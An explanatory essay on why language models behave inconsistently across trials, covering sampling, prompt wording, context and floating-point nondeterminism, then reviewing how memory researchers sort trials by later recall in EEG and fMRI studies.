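# Explaining behaviours a language model shows only intermittently, with trial-sorting designs from neuroscience

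## What does it mean for a model to do something only some of the time?

Much of what large language models do is intermittent. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, or refuse one request and grant another that reads almost the same. Neuroscientists have long faced a similar puzzle with people and animals. One of their methods is trial sorting, in which they group recorded trials by outcome and compare internal activity between the groups. A trial is one occasion on which a subject, or a model, receives an input and produces an outcome that an experimenter can score.

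A user who wants to wash a car asks a chat assistant whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. When the question spread on social media in February 2026, all four assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials. Some models, though, answer correctly only some of the time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a 100-metre version of the question, with twenty trials under each of three sets of surrounding instructions. When the only instruction was to use a structured reasoning template called STAR, the model recommended driving 20 times out of 20. With the same template inside a longer prompt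 of the kind companies use in products, it recommended driving 6 times out of 20, and inside another such prompt, 0 times out of 20.

The user's question was identical in all sixty trials. In the middle condition the surrounding text was identical too, yet six responses recommended driving and fourteen did not. Why did those six recommend it?

### From a prompt to a response

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's list using information from the tokens before it. The numbers computed at each layer are the model's activations. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, so a prompt of twenty tokens produces 720 such lists, each several thousand numbers long.

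From the last layer's activations at the last position, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that are already most probable. If one token is twice as probable as another at T = 1, it is four times as probable at T = 0.5. At temperature zero the software takes the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding. At any higher temperature it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, it appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. A complete response sampled this way is called a rollout.

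Chance enters only at the draw, but its effects last. Once "walk" is on the page, every later token depends on it.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, collected 210 rollouts of the car-wash question from Qwen3-8B under five different system prompts (instructions placed ahead of the user's message). The model recommended walking in 194, driving in 10 and neither in 6. In Jo's first run, a length limit had made reasoning before answering appear to help a good deal. The rate of wrong answers fell as low as 45% under some system prompts, but most of the rollouts without a recommendation had hit the limit before the model finished reasoning. With a longer limit, the rate was 85 to 100%. Some apparent intermittence is an accident of scoring, which is worth ruling out before trying to explain the behaviour.

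### Four sources of intermittence

The most obvious source of intermittent behaviour is a difference between prompts. Li and colleagues wrote a hundred pairs of prompts in which a tiny edit reverses the sensible choice. The first version in each pair contains an unstated obstacle, such as a couch being too heavy to carry, and the edit removes it, in this case by changing "couch" to "lamp". Human raters picked the option that allows for the obstacle in 96% of their judgements on the first versions and 10% on the second, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked it 92% and 31% of the time. The model responds to the edit, but too weakly. Answers can also vary with edits that should make no difference. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the antonyms of a fixed set of words, its accuracy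 varied by a factor of four with the phrasing of the request.

Random sampling of tokens produces variation even when the prompt is fixed. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by sampling each prompt five times at temperature 0.7 and counting how often two answers differed in correctness. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers to the same prompt differed 6.6% of the time, while answers to two different wordings of the same question differed 17.2% of the time. Rewording mattered more than resampling in 11 of the paper's 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

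Repeated runs have more chances to diverge on longer tasks. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 attempt each of a set of desktop tasks ten times. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so on about 42% of tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Sampling does not fully explain this kind of inconsistency. When the researchers set the temperature to zero for three smaller agents, two became more reliable and one became less so, and all three still failed on some repeats of tasks they had solved.

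Models also differ in how much their answers vary when the same question is sampled repeatedly. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine judgements, compared the variation in a model's repeated answers at temperature 1 with the variation among human participants on the same items. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability and Claude Opus 10%. The human figure measures disagreement between people, though, and one person asked repeatedly might vary far less.

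A third source is earlier context. In a conversation the model receives the whole exchange so far, so two users who type the same final message may be giving it different inputs. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested this with tasks such as working out the price of four bags. Partway through, the user suggests two bags instead, then drops the idea. The correct answer is still the price of four, but across eight models and 414 tasks, mean accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4% when the conversation contained a rejected suggestion. It fell to 51.0% when the conversation instead contained clarifying questions that proposed no change.

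A model's own earlier replies are also part of its context. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which a model had failed a task that it could solve from a single complete message. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's recorded messages and let the model regenerate the rest. In 48.4% of the conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, at least one such replacement turned failure into success. This figure somewhat overstates the effect of the edits, because the researchers tried about six replies per conversation and some failures would have vanished on any rerun. But when they also replayed a subset of conversations from one model unedited, the edits still produced a gain beyond that from rerunning alone. So chance variation in an early reply can help cause what happens several turns later.

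The last and least intuitive source is small numerical differences between runs. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

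Rounding differences usually have no visible effect, but they can change which token ranks first when two candidates are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example under greedy decoding. In one run, the model chose "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another, it chose "have", by 46.65% to 46.64%. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a thousand temperature-zero responses to a request about the physicist Richard Feynman, which included 80 distinct texts. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all thousand responses were identical.

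Du and Khan (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that switching between two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware changed the greedy output for 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. But an answer can still be equally correct when its text changes. When Faghih and colleagues reran greedy decoding on identical wordings, correctness differed in only 0.2 to 4.9% of cases. The effect can be larger when responses are long and tests are short. For one reasoning model, Yuan and colleagues measured a standard deviation in accuracy across hardware set-ups of about 9 percentage points on AIME'24, a mathematics contest with thirty problems, and about 1 point on a set of 500.

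### Two meanings of a 5% rate

Suppose two models each misbehave on 5% of trials over the same hundred prompts. Model A has a 5% chance of misbehaving on every prompt. Model B misbehaves every time on five prompts and never on the other ninety-five. An evaluator who runs each prompt once can expect about five failures from either model and cannot tell them apart.

Running each prompt twenty times distinguishes the two models. Model B still fails on the same five prompts, on every run. Model A will fail at least once on about 64 of the hundred prompts, because its chance of passing all twenty runs of any one prompt is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

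Statisticians express this by splitting the total variance of the outcomes into the variance between prompts in their average outcome and the average variance within a prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies this split to language models. Both models here have a total variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, all of it within prompts for Model A and between prompts for Model B.

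Actual models fall somewhere in the middle. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each individual prompt elicits a given behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Many prompts had a small but nonzero probability, below 1%, but much of the risk came from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Averages can hide such differences. When Faghih and colleagues averaged over several wordings of each question in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, two versions of Meta's Llama had mean scores within 0.1 points of each other. Yet one version was 10.0 points better at getting five wordings out of five right, and 9.3 points worse at getting at least one right.

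Model A and Model B call for different explanations. For Model B, a researcher would look for what the five failing prompts have in common by comparing them with the other ninety-five, taking care because prompts differ in many ways. Rerunning one of the five would not show why it fails and others don't. For Model A, comparing prompts would reveal nothing, because every prompt has the same failure rate. The researcher would instead compare rollouts of one prompt, some of which went wrong, to find where they diverged and what the model was computing at that point. The researcher would also need to explain why the rate is 5% rather than zero, since chance doesn't account for that.

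A similar split appears in ordinary reasoning errors. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "committed failure", in which a model settles early on a wrong line of reasoning and can repeat the same wrong answer on every sample, from "persistent uncertainty", in which it never settles and its samples disagree. The paper tells the two apart by how spread out the next-token probabilities are as the reasoning unfolds, and its predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. Taking a majority vote over several samples helps with persistent uncertainty but not with committed failure, because the samples agree on the wrong answer.

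### Looking inside the model

Everything so far concerns outputs. To study what differs inside the model between trials, researchers record its activations and analyse them with a few tools.

A feature is a direction in the space of activations that responds to a recognisable property of the text. For example, activations along one direction might be large whenever the text concerns short distances. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations using a few directions from a large dictionary.

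A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations. One could train a probe to predict "walk" or "drive" from activations recorded before Qwen3-8B gives its recommendation, then test it on rollouts not used in training. Jo cites a similar experiment by Cox and colleagues (2026), in which probes predicted a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks.

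AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive trial above a random negative one. Jo's data contain 10 driving rollouts and 194 walking rollouts, which make 1,940 pairs. A probe for "drive" with an AUC of 0.9 would score the driving rollout higher in 1,746 of these pairs, while random guessing would do so in about half. AUC suits rare behaviours because a probe cannot score well by always predicting the common outcome. A classifier that always answered "walk" would be right on 95% of these trials, but its AUC would be 0.5.

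A high AUC shows that the activations carry information about the outcome, but not that they produce it. Researchers can test whether they do by ablation, which means removing a component or feature from the computation and checking whether the behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues found components in Llama that output words like "cities" when the prompt asks for the capital of Japan. To ablate them, a researcher would set their output to zero and check whether the model still answers "Tokyo".

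These tools are not much use on activations averaged over all trials. Suppose a feature has a value of 2 on the 5% of trials where a model misbehaves and 0 on the rest, which gives an average of 0.1. A second feature that stays at 0.1 on every trial has the same average but is unrelated to the misbehaviour. An average success rate likewise cannot distinguish Model A from Model B. To find the first feature, a researcher has to keep the trials separate and label each with its outcome, much as memory researchers compare items that a person later remembers with items the person later forgets.

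## How do memory researchers compare remembered with forgotten items?

Someone who reads a list of three hundred words will recognise many of them an hour later and miss others, usually without knowing why. To study the difference, memory researchers record brain activity while people read the words, then test which ones they remember. Because the outcome is known only after the recording, the researchers go back and sort the trials by whether each word was remembered, a step they call back-sorting.

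### The procedure

In an early example, *Neural correlates of encoding in an incidental learning paradigm*, Paller, Kutas and Mayes (1987) showed each of sixteen students 300 words, one every two seconds, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (the electroencephalogram, or EEG). The students answered a simple question about each word, such as whether it named something edible, and did not know that a memory test was coming. After the last word they counted backwards in threes for a minute, which kept them from rehearsing. They then wrote down every word they could recall, about 8% of the list. After a break they saw 600 words, half of them new, and said which had appeared before and how confident they were. Their accuracy on this second test averaged 73%.

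The researchers then labelled each recorded trial by whether the student later recognised the word. A single trial is hard to interpret because the brain's response to one word is small compared with the other activity in the recording. Most of that other activity has no fixed relation to the moment the word appears, so it tends to cancel when researchers align many trials to that moment and average them. Averaging n trials shrinks it by a factor of about √n. The resulting curve, called the event-related potential (ERP), shows how the voltage rises and falls after a typical word.

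The researchers compute one curve for the remembered words and one for the forgotten words, and subtract:

D(t) = (1/n_R) Σ_{i in R} x_i(t) − (1/n_F) Σ_{i in F} x_i(t)

Here x_i(t) is the voltage at time t after word i appears, R is the set of n_R words the person later remembers, and F is the set of n_F words the person later forgets. If D(t) differs from zero consistently across participants, there is a subsequent memory effect at that time and electrode.

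Suppose one participant studies eight words. The table gives invented values for the average voltage between 400 and 800 milliseconds after each word appears.

| Word | Voltage (microvolts) | Answer at the later test |
|---|---|---|
| candle | 6.0 | old, sure |
| bread | 5.0 | old, sure |
| hawk | 4.0 | old, sure |
| ladder | 3.0 | old, unsure |
| anvil | 2.0 | old, unsure |
| otter | 4.5 | new |
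| soup | 3.5 | new |
| violin | 1.0 | new |

The five words the participant recognises have a mean of 20/5 = 4.0 microvolts, and the three missed words have a mean of 9/3 = 3.0 microvolts. The difference is 1.0 microvolt, which happens to match the effect Paller and colleagues found across all their tasks.

The two groups overlap a good deal. The forgotten word "otter" produced a larger response than three of the five remembered words. The remembered word has the higher voltage in 10 of the 15 possible pairs of a remembered and a forgotten word, which gives an AUC of 0.67. A real difference between averages can therefore be a poor guide to whether any one word is remembered.

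### From scalp recordings to brain imaging

*Observing memory encoding while it unfolds* (Mecklinger and Kamp, 2023) traces the method to a 1980 study by Sanquist and colleagues, in which participants judged words by their meaning, sound or spelling. Words that participants later recognised tended to produce a more positive voltage between 450 and 750 milliseconds, towards the back of the head, especially after judgements of meaning. The sample was very small, and no statistical test confirmed the pattern. Paller and colleagues also pointed out that words judged "yes" were both remembered better and followed by a larger positive voltage, and that Sanquist's team could not calculate the memory difference with that factor removed.

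In the 1987 experiment, students answered four kinds of question about words, in blocks of 25 words. Two were about meaning (is it edible, is it living?) and two were about letters (does it have exactly two vowels, are its first and last letters in alphabetical order?). The voltage difference between recognised and unrecognised words was 2.2 microvolts for the edible question, 1.1 for the living question, and 0.4 and 0.3 for the two letter questions. This variation between tasks was statistically reliable only at electrodes towards the front of the head.

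Part of the overall difference came from mixing tasks. The alphabetical question led to both poor memory and small voltages, and the forgotten group contained a disproportionate number of words from that task. But the difference remained when the researchers looked only at the edible question, and also when they looked only at words that had received a "yes", so something besides the task distinguished the words students would remember from those they would forget.

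Scalp electrodes time brain signals well but locate them only roughly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity much better, by measuring changes in blood oxygen. These changes peak several seconds after the activity that triggers them, and for years researchers dealt with the delay by averaging over long blocks of a single task. The first experiment in *Building Memories* (Wagner, Schacter and colleagues, 1998) worked this way. Twelve people alternated between deciding whether words were abstract or concrete and deciding whether they were in upper or lower case. They later recognised 85% of the words from the meaning task and 47% from the case task, and the meaning task produced more activity in parts of the left frontal and temporal lobes. This design shows which task is better for memory, but it averages the scanner data for all the words in a block, so it can't show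 why a person doing one task remembers "candle" and forgets "otter".

For their second experiment, Wagner and colleagues used newer methods that estimate a separate response for each type of trial even when the types are intermixed. Thirteen people made the same abstract-or-concrete decision about 480 words, then took a surprise memory test about twenty minutes later. The left prefrontal cortex, which is involved in working with the meanings of words, had been more active for words that people later recognised confidently than for words they missed. The same was true of the left parahippocampal gyrus, a strip of cortex that carries most of the input to the hippocampus, and the neighbouring fusiform gyrus. Visual and motor areas were active during the task but showed no such difference. The difference in the other areas remained when the researchers matched the two groups of trials for response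 time, which argues against the explanation that people had just spent longer on the words they later remembered.

*Making Memories* (Brewer, Zhao and colleagues, 1998), published in the same issue of *Science*, used pictures instead of words. The researchers scanned six people as they judged whether 96 photographs showed indoor or outdoor scenes. Half an hour later, the participants clearly remembered 25% of the pictures, found 27% merely familiar and had forgotten 48%. In all six participants, activity in the parahippocampal cortex on both sides of the brain was highest for remembered pictures and lowest for forgotten ones. The frontal effect was on the right this time, which may reflect the difference between scenes and words, but the researchers imaged only four slices of the brain and could have missed effects on the left.

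### Several processes under one name

Paller and colleagues called their difference "Dm", which they defined as any ERP difference based on later memory performance. They said they did not know which processes it reflected. Later writers usually expanded "Dm" to "difference due to memory", which sounds more like a single process. Mecklinger and Kamp consider the label misleading because the difference can be broken down into several processes with different roles, and they report that "subsequent memory effect" has largely replaced it. Some papers still use the old name, including *Neural oscillations and event-related potentials reveal how semantic congruence drives long-term memory*.

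In their review, Mecklinger and Kamp sort the brain activity that follows a word or picture into three components. Between about 300 and 600 milliseconds, items that people will later remember tend to produce a more positive voltage over the front of the head. Mecklinger and Kamp attribute this early frontal effect to the processing of meaning. It usually appears in tasks that require people to think about meaning, and it is often a smaller N400, a negative voltage that other research links to retrieving a word's meaning. Recordings from inside the brain fit this timing. Fernández and colleagues studied epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted before surgery. At around 440 milliseconds, activity in the rhinal cortex, near the hippocampus, differed between words the patients would recall and words they would not. Activity in the hippocampus itself began to differ at about 500 milliseconds.

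An early parietal effect, over the upper back of the head, begins at around 350 to 500 milliseconds. Its proposed function is to bind the features of an item into one detailed memory. In a study by Otten and Donchin, words that stood out from their list because of their own colour or size showed the effect, but words that stood out because of a frame some distance away did not. Standing out therefore isn't enough to produce the effect, which seems to depend on whether the unusual feature becomes part of the memory of the word.

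The late frontal effect starts at about 550 milliseconds and can last more than a second. It is most typical of people who connect items with each other or with things they already know. In a 1984 experiment by Karis and colleagues, participants who said they had memorised words by making up stories or complex images showed a frontal effect from 540 milliseconds onwards. Those who repeated the words to themselves showed the earlier parietal effect.

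Different processes can lead to equally good memory. Kamp and colleagues had people learn word pairs either as a new compound with a definition or as separate words in a sentence. Memory for the pairs did not differ between the conditions, but the early frontal and parietal effects appeared only for the compounds. The late frontal effect appeared in both conditions.

This scheme organises a rather untidy literature, and parts of it may not last. Voltages from different sources mix at the scalp, so researchers cannot always tell a frontal effect from a parietal one. Some studies find a single frontal effect that runs from about 300 milliseconds to well past a second, so the early and late frontal effects may not be separate.

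Imaging cannot resolve these timings but locates the activity more precisely. *Neural and cognitive dynamics leading to the formation of strong memories* (Kim, 2024) pooled 36 experiments that compared all remembered items with forgotten ones. Activity was higher for remembered items in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex and in the fusiform gyrus on both sides, in the left middle temporal gyrus, and in the hippocampus and parahippocampal gyrus. Several of these regions belong to a network that directs attention to the outside world.

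Some regions show the reverse. *Age moderation of the association between negative subsequent memory effects* reports that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and parts of the parietal lobe is higher for items that people will forget, and that the difference is smaller in older adults than in young ones. These areas belong to the default mode network, which is active during mind-wandering. Kim interprets the two patterns together as a sign that people's attention drifts during the task and that they learn less when it does. That is plausible, but some words and pictures are also easier for almost everyone to remember, and comparing remembered with forgotten items does not separate the two explanations.

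### The same difference with the opposite sign

The brain activity that predicts whether people will remember a word depends on what they are doing with it, which suggests that there is no single brain process for storing memories. Mecklinger and Kamp describe a 2001 experiment by Otten and Rugg in which participants sometimes judged whether a word referred to something living and sometimes made an alphabetic judgement about its letters. In the living task, words that people later recognised had produced a more positive voltage over the front of the head than words they didn't recognise, starting almost at once and lasting nearly two seconds. In the alphabetic task, the later-recognised words had produced a more negative voltage, with similar timing.

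Pooling the two tasks could easily hide both effects. If D is +1 microvolt in one task and −1 in the other, and each contributes equal numbers of remembered and forgotten words, the pooled difference is zero. Across the wider literature, Mecklinger and Kamp find that positive effects mostly occur with familiar material and attention to meaning. Negative effects, or none, tend to occur with attention to appearance, as with locations, meaningless shapes and invented words. They don't yet offer a detailed account of the negative effects because too few studies have examined them. They also note that Otten and Rugg's two tasks took different amounts of time, which may have contributed to the opposite effects.

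The result depends on the memory test as well as the study task. Bridger and Wilding showed people words at different places on a screen and asked them to judge either how pleasant each word was or how hard it would be to draw. They then tested memory for either the word's location or the judgement. From about 900 milliseconds after a word appeared during study, a more negative voltage predicted memory for its location, and a more positive voltage predicted memory for the judgement. The recordings x_i(t) came from the same study procedure in both cases, and only the rule for assigning trials to R and F differed.

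Whether a subsequent memory effect appears can depend on the memory test. In a 1990 study, Paller found the effect when people tried to recall the words, but not when they completed word beginnings, a test that can reveal traces of memory without asking people to remember. Mecklinger and Kamp conclude that the effect identifies processes during study that help with a particular kind of later retrieval. The common shorthand "encoding activity" suggests something more general than the evidence supports.

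### Activity before the word appears

Researchers can apply the same subtraction to the voltage recorded before a word appears. In a 2006 experiment by Otten and colleagues, also described by Mecklinger and Kamp, a cue told participants whether the next word would need a decision about its meaning or its spelling. After a cue for meaning, the voltage over the front of the head was more negative before words that participants later remembered than before words they forgot. The difference began around 300 milliseconds before the word and was largest at about the moment it appeared. The cue for spelling produced no reliable difference. Once the word appeared, the usual positive effect followed.

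The early activity cannot be a reaction to the word, because the participant has not yet seen it and the cue does not reveal it. Mecklinger and Kamp think the activity is more likely to reflect deliberate preparation than passing changes in alertness. Random changes in alertness should affect memory under all conditions, but the effect depends on what the cue announces. Gruber and Otten, for example, offered money for remembering certain words. Activity before the word predicted memory only when the reward was high, and in this study the more positive voltage went with remembering.

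The timing also depends on what people are preparing for. *Sustained and transient attentional processes modulate neural predictors of memory encoding* describes an experiment in which participants either stayed with one task or switched to another. When they stayed, frontal voltage between two seconds and one second before a word differed depending on whether they would later remember it. When they switched, the voltage differed only in the final second. One interpretation is that people who have just changed tasks need longer to get ready.

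Pre-stimulus effects are harder to reproduce than those that follow the stimulus. *ERP Correlates of Encoding Success and Encoding Selectivity in Attention Switching* reports clear differences after the stimulus but inconclusive ones before it, with relatively few trials in each condition. Because the sign and timing of pre-stimulus effects vary so much between studies, a researcher who looks for one without a firm prediction has many chances to find one by accident.

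### What counts as remembered

A recognition test gives the researcher some freedom in how to divide items into remembered and forgotten, and this choice can change the result even when the recordings are the same. In the invented example, the participant was sure about three words and unsure about two. Counting all five as remembered gives the difference of 1.0 microvolt calculated earlier. Excluding the unsure words raises the remembered mean to 15/3 = 5.0 and the difference to 2.0. Treating the unsure answers as guesses and moving those words to the forgotten group lowers that group's mean to 14/5 = 2.8, and the difference becomes 2.2.

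Researchers have good reason to count only confident answers as remembered, because lucky guesses dilute the remembered group. In the word experiment by Wagner and colleagues, people gave a confident "old" to 52% of the words they had studied and 7% of the new ones, so a confident "old" was good evidence that a word had been studied. They gave an unsure "old" to 24% of studied words and 20% of new ones, which is hardly better than guessing. Paller and colleagues had found that words students later recognised with high confidence produced an average late positive voltage of 3.6 microvolts, against 2.6 for words recognised with low confidence. However, confidence was lower for words from the letter tasks, so the mixture of tasks may explain some of that gap.

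Many imaging studies now compare only strong memories with forgotten items, on the assumption that this contrast is more sensitive. Kim tested the assumption by comparing 31 experiments of this kind with the 36 that counted every remembered item. The assumption held for most of the brain. The strong-memory contrast was more closely associated with the lower prefrontal cortex, especially on the left, and with several regions involved in directing attention. Outside the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, no region was more closely associated with the contrast that counted every remembered item.

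A significant hippocampal effect appeared in 11 of the 31 strong-memory experiments (35%) and 12 of the other 36 (33%). This similarity is surprising because damage to the hippocampus and the tissue around it can leave a person unable to form new memories of events, so one might expect strong memories to depend on it most. A small area on the left favoured strong memories and a small area on the right favoured the broader contrast. No current theory predicts this pattern, and Kim declines to interpret it. The comparison is limited because the two sets of experiments involved different people and materials, and the broader contrast also includes strong memories. Kim favours the explanation that the hippocampal effect is real but small.

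A more recent experiment fits that view. In *Predictions and declarative memory encoding*, Raykov, Gurunandan and colleagues (2026) tested SLIMM, the theory that the hippocampus supports memory for unexpected events and the medial prefrontal cortex supports memory for expected ones. In one task, participants saw objects in likely or unlikely places, such as an alarm clock on a bedside shelf or on a pillow. In the other, a picture completed a familiar saying in an expected or unexpected way. The later tests offered three options that were about equally expected, so people could not do well just by choosing the most sensible one. The researchers counted an item as forgotten if the participant called the answer a guess. They analysed data from 35 people in the first task and 40 in the second.

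Memory was best at the extremes of expectation in both tasks, as SLIMM predicts. But the difference in brain activity between remembered and forgotten trials did not depend on expectation in the way SLIMM requires in either region. The hippocampus, analysed by itself, showed no significant subsequent memory effect. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data from the second task were five to six times as probable without a hippocampal effect as with one. For the first task the ratio was only about two, which is weak evidence either way.

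The scanning seems to have worked, since comparisons across the whole brain showed the usual pattern of more activity for remembered items in visual areas and less in the medial prefrontal cortex. Raykov and colleagues call the lack of a hippocampal effect surprising, but they chose their sample size to detect medium effects and could have missed a small one. By Kim's count, about two thirds of published experiments also report no significant hippocampal effect.

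An effect did appear when the researchers used activity in both regions together to predict whether a person would remember each trial, rather than comparing average activity between remembered and forgotten trials. More hippocampal activity predicted remembering, and more medial prefrontal activity predicted forgetting. The earlier comparison likely missed this because activity in the two regions rose and fell together from trial to trial. In an analysis of the hippocampus alone, the link between medial prefrontal activity and forgetting could therefore largely cancel the link between hippocampal activity and remembering.

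## Does the difference come from the brain's state or from the item?

*Towards theoretically understanding how long-term memory semantics can support working memory performance* reports that people recall concrete words such as "jacket" and "pencil" better than abstract ones such as "jealous" and "peace". According to *Fine-Grained Concreteness Effects on Word Processing and Representation Across Three Tasks* (2025), abstract words also seem to rely more on brain systems for language, and concrete words more on those for imagery and perception. If an experimenter sorts a mixed list of words by whether people later remembered them, the remembered group will therefore contain a larger share of concrete words. The two groups will then differ in activity related to imagery, even if that activity has no effect on memory.

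Suppose a participant studies 40 concrete and 40 abstract words. Every concrete word produces a response of 5 microvolts and every abstract word 3, whether or not the participant later remembers it. The participant remembers 30 of the concrete words and 10 of the abstract ones. The remembered words then average (30 × 5 + 10 × 3)/40 = 4.5 microvolts, and the forgotten words (10 × 5 + 30 × 3)/40 = 3.5. The usual analysis subtracts the second average from the first and finds a subsequent memory effect of 1.0 microvolt, even though remembered and forgotten words of the same type produce identical responses.

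This is an item effect, a difference between outcome groups that arises because the groups contain different items. A state effect is a difference that remains when the item and its context are the same. If people who remembered "pencil" were more alert when it appeared than people who forgot it, and their brain activity showed this, the difference in activity would be a state effect. Researchers who explained subsequent memory effects by attention or fatigue usually had states in mind. The distinction matters in practice because someone who hopes to improve memory by stimulating the brain needs a signal that marks good moments for learning, and a signal that marks only easy words may be of little use.

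### Memorability and serial position

Concreteness is only one of the properties that make an item easy to remember. Researchers call their combined influence memorability, the likelihood that people in general will remember the item. In the usual test for images, described in *ERP effects at encoding* (Deng and Federmeier, 2026), viewers watch a long series and press a key whenever an image repeats. An image's score is the proportion of viewers who notice its repeat. Different groups of viewers produce much the same ranking, and a neural network can predict it from the images alone. It is less clear why some images are more memorable than others. Colour, beauty and interest all predict memorability weakly, and people are poor at judging it.

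An item's serial position, its place in the list, also affects recall. People recall items from the beginning and end of a list best, although even half a minute of arithmetic before the test removes much of the advantage for items at the end. Brain activity also changes over the course of a list, so, as with concreteness, a difference in activity between remembered and forgotten items may reflect their positions.

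A well-known subsequent memory effect, higher gamma power while people study words they later recall, seems to have come largely from serial position. Gamma power tends to be high at the start of a list, where recall is also good. Earlier EEG work had linked successful learning to more theta power (3–5 cycles per second), less alpha power (10–12) and more gamma power (40–128). Falkenburg, Broitman and Kahana (2026), in *Spectral Correlates of Encoding Distinguish Good from Poor Learners*, checked this with recordings from 98 young adults. Each attended 24 sessions and studied 24 lists of 24 words per session, for a total of more than 1.3 million trials. After the researchers adjusted for serial position, gamma power was practically identical for recalled and forgotten words. The estimated difference was 0.0002 standard deviations, and with so many trials even a very small effect would have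 shown up.

The other two effects remained, but they were small. Theta power was 0.031 standard deviations higher for recalled words, and alpha power was 0.067 lower. The words' memorability may still explain part of these differences, because the model adjusted for the person, the list and the position but not for the word itself.

### An experiment with one fixed order

Adjusting for one property at a time can leave others unadjusted, and the properties also interact. For example, an odd word may stand out among ordinary words but go unnoticed among other odd ones. Ideally, a researcher would give one person the same word in the same place many times, as one can rerun a prompt with a language model, but a person can study a word for the first time only once. The nearest substitute is to compare many people who study the same word under the same conditions.

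Most memory experiments don't allow this, because they present the items in a different random order to each participant. Randomising keeps the result from depending on a particular order, but it also means that hardly any two people see "pencil" in the same place with the same neighbours. Forty-five items have about 10^56 possible orders, far too many to measure how memorable each item is in each order.

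Halpern, Tubridy and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying causal subsequent memory effects*, avoided the problem by showing everyone the same items in the same order. The proportion of people who remember an item then reflects the item, its position, its neighbours and any interaction between them. But that proportion applies only to this order, and it doesn't separate the effect of the item from the effect of its position.

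The researchers analysed data from 57 people who learned 45 Lithuanian words with their English translations while lying in an fMRI scanner. Each pair appeared five times, for four seconds at a time. Between pairs, participants judged whether numbers were odd or even, to prevent rehearsal. After leaving the scanner, they saw each pair again and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to remember it in three days, a rating known as a judgement of learning. About 72 hours later, they saw each Lithuanian word and typed its English translation.

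The median participant recalled 37% of the pairs, and the median pair was familiar enough for 33% of participants to recall it. Pairs differed more than people did, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points against 15. To find out how much of the outcome these differences could predict without any brain data, the researchers used an item-response model, a type of model that is common in educational testing:

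P(recalled) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_s + δ·o_s + b_w)))

Here θ_s is the ability of person s, and b_w is the easiness of word pair w at its place in the list. The term o_s is 1 for the thirteen people who took the final test online and 0 for the rest, and δ is the difference that taking it online makes. For someone with an ability of −0.5 who took the test in the laboratory, an easy pair with b = 1 gives a total of 0.5 and a 62% chance of recall. A hard pair with b = −1 gives a total of −1.5 and an 18% chance.

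The researchers fitted the model to all but one of the participants, tested it on the person left out, and repeated this for each participant. The average AUC was 0.72. A person's ability raises or lowers all of that person's predictions together, so it can't change how the model ranks the pairs. The 0.72 therefore comes from differences between the pairs, as measured by how well other people had remembered them.

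The researchers then tried to predict recall from brain activity. They used the average activity in each region and three measures of its spatial pattern: how similar the pattern was each time a person saw the same pair, how similar it was to the person's patterns for other pairs, and how similar it was to other people's patterns for the same pair. Some models covered 100 regions of the cortex, some covered 19 regions chosen for their likely role in the task, and some covered only the hippocampus. Several predicted recall better than chance in people they had not been fitted to, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.63. These are successful subsequent memory effects by the usual standard, but the test results of 56 other people were a better predictor of whether a person would recall a pair than scans of that person learning it.

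To see whether the scans added anything to those test results, the researchers combined the two:

P(recalled) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_s + δ·o_s + b_w + β·x_ws)))

The new term contains x_ws, the brain measurements for person s and pair w, and β, their weights. The other three terms stay fixed at the values already estimated, as what statisticians call an offset. If a pair produces strong activity in everyone and everyone tends to remember it, b_w already accounts for that. The brain data can improve the ranking only by helping to identify the pairs that a particular person will remember or forget contrary to what the fixed terms predict.

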